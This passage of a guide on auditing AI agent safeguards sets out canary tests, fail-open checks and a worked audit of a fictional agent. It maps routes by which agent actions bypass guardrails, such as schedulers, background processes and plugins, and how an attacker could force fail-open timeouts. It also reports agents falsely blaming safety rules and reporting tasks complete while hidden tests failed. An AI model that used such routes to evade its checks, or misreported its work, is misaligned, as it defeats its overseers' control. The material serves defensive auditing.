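Searching the code will reveal an ethics engine that nothing calls, but it can miss one whose verdict has no effect. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source guardrail toolkit. A detector reported a match for a forbidden text pattern, but no code blocked the output in response, so it went through.

Liao looks for these faults with a canary, a harmless marker that the safeguard should catch, such as a made-up password or the name of a forbidden tool. The tester puts the marker only on the path being tested and records whether it reached the check and whether the program stopped the action. By comparing software before and after repairs, Liao confirmed 18 faults in 11 groups of projects. Fourteen of the faults affected enforcement, for instance by letting through content that the program should have blocked.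 In the five cases where Liao compared kinds of tests, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

These numbers don't measure how common the problem is, because Liao searched specifically for relevant repairs. A later review of 300 recent proposals for code changes confirmed only one more case.

Larkspur could run a canary test every time it starts. It would propose a payment to a fictional forbidden supplier and shut down unless the engine blocked it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a case study of an agent system in everyday use, explains why such tests are necessary where failures are silent: "an unvalidated guard is indistinguishable from a vacuous one". The supplier's name should vary, since a developer could write code that blocks one fixed canary and nothing else.

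### Testing every route

An agent can often reach the same result in several ways. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which paths different kinds of control can check. A simple gateway, which inspects network requests to outside tools, checks one. The agent program's own permission system checks five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check at least 13.

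Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel. They include direct file changes by the agent program, tasks it hands to a scheduler, and background processes that keep running after an approved command has finished. Adding a gateway to the permission system doesn't close these paths, because they bypass both.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions. With a gateway and a permission system both in place, eight of the actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, the kernel-level control they tested, also failed to check eight, but seven of those were tool requests that the other two controls had checked. Together, the three controls would apparently have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are based on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, and the control's decision could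 still be wrong.

Different operating modes can provide additional routes to the same action. Dai and colleagues found that in 123 of the 157 agent projects they studied, an action checked in interactive use might also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. They describe these as situations to review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

A developer who can't cover every route can at least list the gaps. For example, API7 states in its AISIX gateway documentation that guardrails don't check files that users upload or download.

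### Breaking the check on purpose

Labels are a poor guide to what happens when a check fails. Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for a guardrail library, calls the default mode "Fail-safe", but a guardrail that crashes in this mode doesn't stop the request, so the library fails open. The page explains this clearly, but a developer who sees only the label could easily assume the opposite.

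*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a fail-closed design for a tool that keeps confidential data out of requests to coding agents. The tool blocks a request if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, can't be reached, or returns something the program can't interpret. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

A safe default for errors isn't enough if the safeguard is turned off. According to *Vigil Guard*, LiteLLM's guide to connecting a guardrail to its gateway, the gateway by default blocks requests when the guardrail service is unreachable, but it doesn't run the guardrail on every request unless the operator changes another setting.

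An auditor can test how a guardrail fails by disconnecting the network, removing the guardrail's access key or making it return nonsense. This is worth doing even if the guardrail seems to work under normal conditions. Among cases where an agent's code contradicted an expected condition, Weng and colleagues attributed 44 percent to fail-open handling, although they defined that term broadly.

### Enforced rules and requested ones

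Many projects give coding agents a file of instructions, often called AGENTS.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,053 such instructions with the code changes that agents later made. Agents always followed 54 percent of the instructions and never followed 37 percent.

Much of that split could come from thin evidence, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant code changes. A manual check also found that only 71 percent of the scripts that measured compliance correctly implemented the instruction. Just 18 of the instructions concerned security, so the study is better evidence about coding conventions than about safety rules.

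Agents may not even open an ordinary project document that contains a rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents opened the policy file in 3.5 percent of 347 runs. When told the rules directly, they reliably added a step such as a disclosure, but none reliably withdrew its work. That is a bad sign for safety rules, which often require an agent to stop.

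Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare a written rules file with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests. Agents attempted to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service seven times. The experiment shows that a gate can stop a request whatever the model has read. It can't show how well the rules file works alone, because a setup error meant the file was never tested at these boundaries without the gate.

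In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for enforcement outside the model. They reviewed 52 incidents and judged that controls such as sandboxes, filters and permission checks could have fully prevented 40. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, and it assumes that the controls would have worked. The figure supports adding such controls, but it isn't evidence that any particular one works.

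### Measuring misses and false alarms

Making a guardrail stricter can reduce its misses but causes more false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this trade-off. For a fixed set of actions and fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. Adding rules or combining classifiers can't lower that limit without new information.

Ray also shows why accuracy on recorded actions may not predict performance in use. Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. For example, if Larkspur can't pay an invoice directly, it might ask a plugin to pay it. A test on recordings wouldn't include that second attempt.

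Error rates can also depend on language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes guardrails built from an evaluation of advice for refugees and asylum seekers. The same policies, written in English and Farsi, produced different scores. Guardrails given only the text often approved claims they couldn't verify, such as whether an aid organization existed.

Pakzad and a colleague then had 35 people compare guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The two versions reached the same verdict 90 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, and the participants chose their own examples. In one case, though, the search uncovered a factual error that the other version missed.

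*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding one harmless, unrelated document to the context could change their decisions. A guardrail for Larkspur therefore needs testing on long email threads with attachments, not just on isolated sentences.

Testing a safeguard requires measuring errors, not just counting refusals. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents whose tools had silently failed and found that the agents blamed safety rules for the failure in 0.25 percent of cases with a neutral prompt and 3.95 percent with one that emphasized safety. A dashboard could count each of these cases as a successful block.

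### Outside tests and real consequences

An outside test is most useful when the tester chooses the attacks and examines the whole system. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing components separately misses what happens when they interact. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds records of late-night work, another service predicts a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report over a passing remark, even though each component might pass its own test.

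Testers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Dhuri found that in 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing, while more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests failed. The agent's own tests had passed, so these reports weren't necessarily false, but they were a poor guide to whether the work met the requirements. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) avoids relying on such reports by separately recording which tools an agent uses, what it accesses and what its components send one another.

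Ng and colleagues call evidence "hard" if a program can verify it without trusting the model, for example by rerunning a test. A model's statement that it ran the test is "soft" evidence. They examined public documentation for 12 agent systems and found that all 12 recorded tool output at least in part, but only two, one of them a research benchmark, clearly required checkable evidence before accepting work as finished.

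A message saying "safety review complete" is soft evidence that a safeguard affects the project. A release that the developers postponed after a failed safety test, with a public record of the failure and the repair, is much harder evidence. But passing ordinary tests isn't enough to show that code is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded agent runs, and its analysis focuses on insecure code that passes its tests.

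Changes to the code are more convincing than new promises. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of 118 agent failures, the developer responded to 38 with executable code such as automatic checks, and to 23 with written rules. The remaining 57 needed only a correction to a document or record. The new code sometimes caused new failures, so an auditor should check both that a fix exists and that it worked.

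### A ten-minute check for users

A user who can search a repository but doesn't write code can still check a good deal:

1. **One minute:** Find the safety claim and the harm it names. If it names none, don't rely on it.
2. **Two minutes:** Search the repository for the safeguard's name. Ignore results in its own file, its tests and the documentation. If there are no others, the safeguard may not be connected.
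3. **Two minutes:** Look up whether it is on by default, and what happens if it crashes or times out.
4. **Three minutes:** Ask the agent to do something harmless that the safeguard should stop, such as deleting an empty test file. Then ask it to do the same thing another way.
5. **Two minutes:** Search the project's reported issues for the safeguard's name and "bypass". See whether the maintainers fixed what people found.

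If any step gives a bad result or no clear answer, the user should act as if the safeguard weren't there. A good result shows only that the safeguard worked on the routes the user tried. Either way, it's sensible to give Larkspur a separate email account and a payment card with a low limit, which reduce the damage even if every claim in the README is false.

### A longer procedure for auditors

An auditor needs a copy of the system that can't reach real accounts, and enough time to repeat each test:

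1. Write down the exact claim, the threat model, the software version and the settings.
2. List every route to the actions the safeguard is supposed to control. Compare the list with operating system records from a trial run, which may reveal routes the code review missed.
3. Put a canary on each route. Record separately whether the safeguard saw it, what it decided and whether the action took effect.
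4. Make the check time out, crash and return an unreadable answer.
5. Test harmful and harmless actions that the developers haven't seen, in the languages and kinds of documents that real users have.
6. Run the whole agent with and without the safeguard.
7. Look for past findings that delayed a release or changed the code, and repeat the original tests on the repaired version.
8. Publish the results with the version number, the error rates and a list of what the audit didn't cover.

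For the code review, *AIRA* (2026) provides a checklist of 15 common faults in AI-generated code. They include reporting success after a critical failure, suppressing errors, and having a setting that disables safeguards. Software can look for most of the faults, but a person is needed to notice when two code paths meant to follow the same rule have diverged.

### An invented audit

Suppose Larkspur's developers have connected the ethics engine and replaced its list of forbidden words with a trained classifier. They claim that it "reviews every action and blocks harmful ones". An auditor finds 12 routes by which Larkspur can send messages, change files or spend money. Canaries show that the engine covers seven. The other five include scheduled emails and a plugin with its own network connection.

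In 1,000 calls, the engine times out 20 times and Larkspur goes ahead each time, so it fails open on 2 percent of calls. When the engine is working, it catches 160 of 200 harmful test actions, a recall of 0.8. The share of all harmful actions that it stops is

effective coverage = share on covered routes × share of calls that work × recall

= 7/12 × 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

The engine therefore stops about 46 percent of harmful actions, if those actions are spread evenly across the routes and the three factors are independent. The auditor can use the same calculation to see which repair would help most.

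| Situation | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| As the auditor found it | 46% |
| The engine fails closed | 47% |
| Recall rises to 0.95 | 54% |
| The engine covers all 12 routes | 78% |
| Every harmful action takes an uncovered route | 0% |

Covering the missing routes would do far more than improving the classifier. But an attacker wouldn't spread harmful actions evenly across routes. Someone who knows about the plugin could send them all through it, and the engine would stop none. An attacker who can make the engine time out would get the same result on the covered routes, because the engine fails open. Repairing that fault is therefore more important than the small gain suggests.

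Retries also reduce the protection. If Larkspur retries once after a refusal, using a randomly chosen route, and the two attempts are independent, the engine would stop both only about 21 percent of the time (0.46²).

The auditor should also measure false alarms. If Larkspur took 200 harmless actions a day, spread evenly over the 12 routes, and the engine wrongly blocked 5 percent of those it reviewed, its user would face about six unnecessary refusals a day. Many users would switch the engine off, reducing its effective coverage to zero.

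The audit supports a narrower claim than the one in the README:

> The ethics engine checks 7 of the 12 ways Larkspur can act, listed below. In an outside test, it caught 160 of 200 harmful actions taken in those 7 ways. If the engine doesn't respond in time, Larkspur goes ahead without the check.

### Objections to the tests

Developers can learn to pass any published test without making their safeguard much better. Recall figures are especially easy to inflate, because a developer can tune a classifier to known attacks. Outside testers can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks private and replacing them regularly. It is harder to game tests of whether a safeguard is connected, which routes it covers and what happens when it fails, since the simplest way to pass a changing canary test on every route is to connect the safeguard to every route.

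Tamper-resistant records help only partly. Ng and colleagues propose a log whose entries are linked by hashes, as in KNOX. This makes it harder for an agent to rewrite its history, but a developer who controls both the log and the program that verifies it could rebuild the whole chain, so outside testing is still necessary.

Audits can also be a heavy burden for volunteers. Ng and colleagues think the main effort is deciding what evidence each task requires, which they describe as a one-time job. That seems too optimistic for a project that changes every week. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that written statements not covered by an automatic check went out of date whenever the underlying work changed.

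The effort spent testing a safeguard should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that summarizes public news doesn't need the same audit as one with access to a bank account. Even a busy maintainer can usually write three sentences saying what a safeguard is for, whether code enforces it, and what happens when it fails. Users can do the ten-minute check without the maintainer's help. Even if nobody has time to do more, users shouldn't rely on an untested safeguard.

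Critics can do harm by calling every incomplete safeguard "theater". API7 told its customers that its guardrails don't check uploaded files. A competitor with the same gap might say nothing and look better. If critics punish only the gaps that developers disclose, developers will disclose fewer of them. An auditor can avoid this by judging the safeguard against its stated purpose and reporting the answer to each question instead of a single verdict. Questions about purpose and published error rates favor partial safeguards whose developers are honest about them, but asking whether a safeguard has ever blocked a release is less fair to a new project, which may not have had reason to block one.

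Reading public code is much less informative when someone else runs the program. Neumann and Singh point out that an open model can be part of a system whose other parts are hidden. The operator of a LiteLLM gateway, for example, decides whether a guardrail runs on every request, and customers can't see that setting in the public repository.

Customers of a hosted service can still ask what the safeguard is for, look for published error rates and outside tests, and try harmless canaries where the terms of service allow it. A canary result may no longer hold after the operator changes a setting. The kind of proof Jin and colleagues developed can show that a particular guardrail ran on a particular answer. Hidden routes and behavior during failures are hardest to test from outside, so a business for which these matter should get the operator's answers about them in writing and ask to test a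 copy of the service with the guardrail disconnected.
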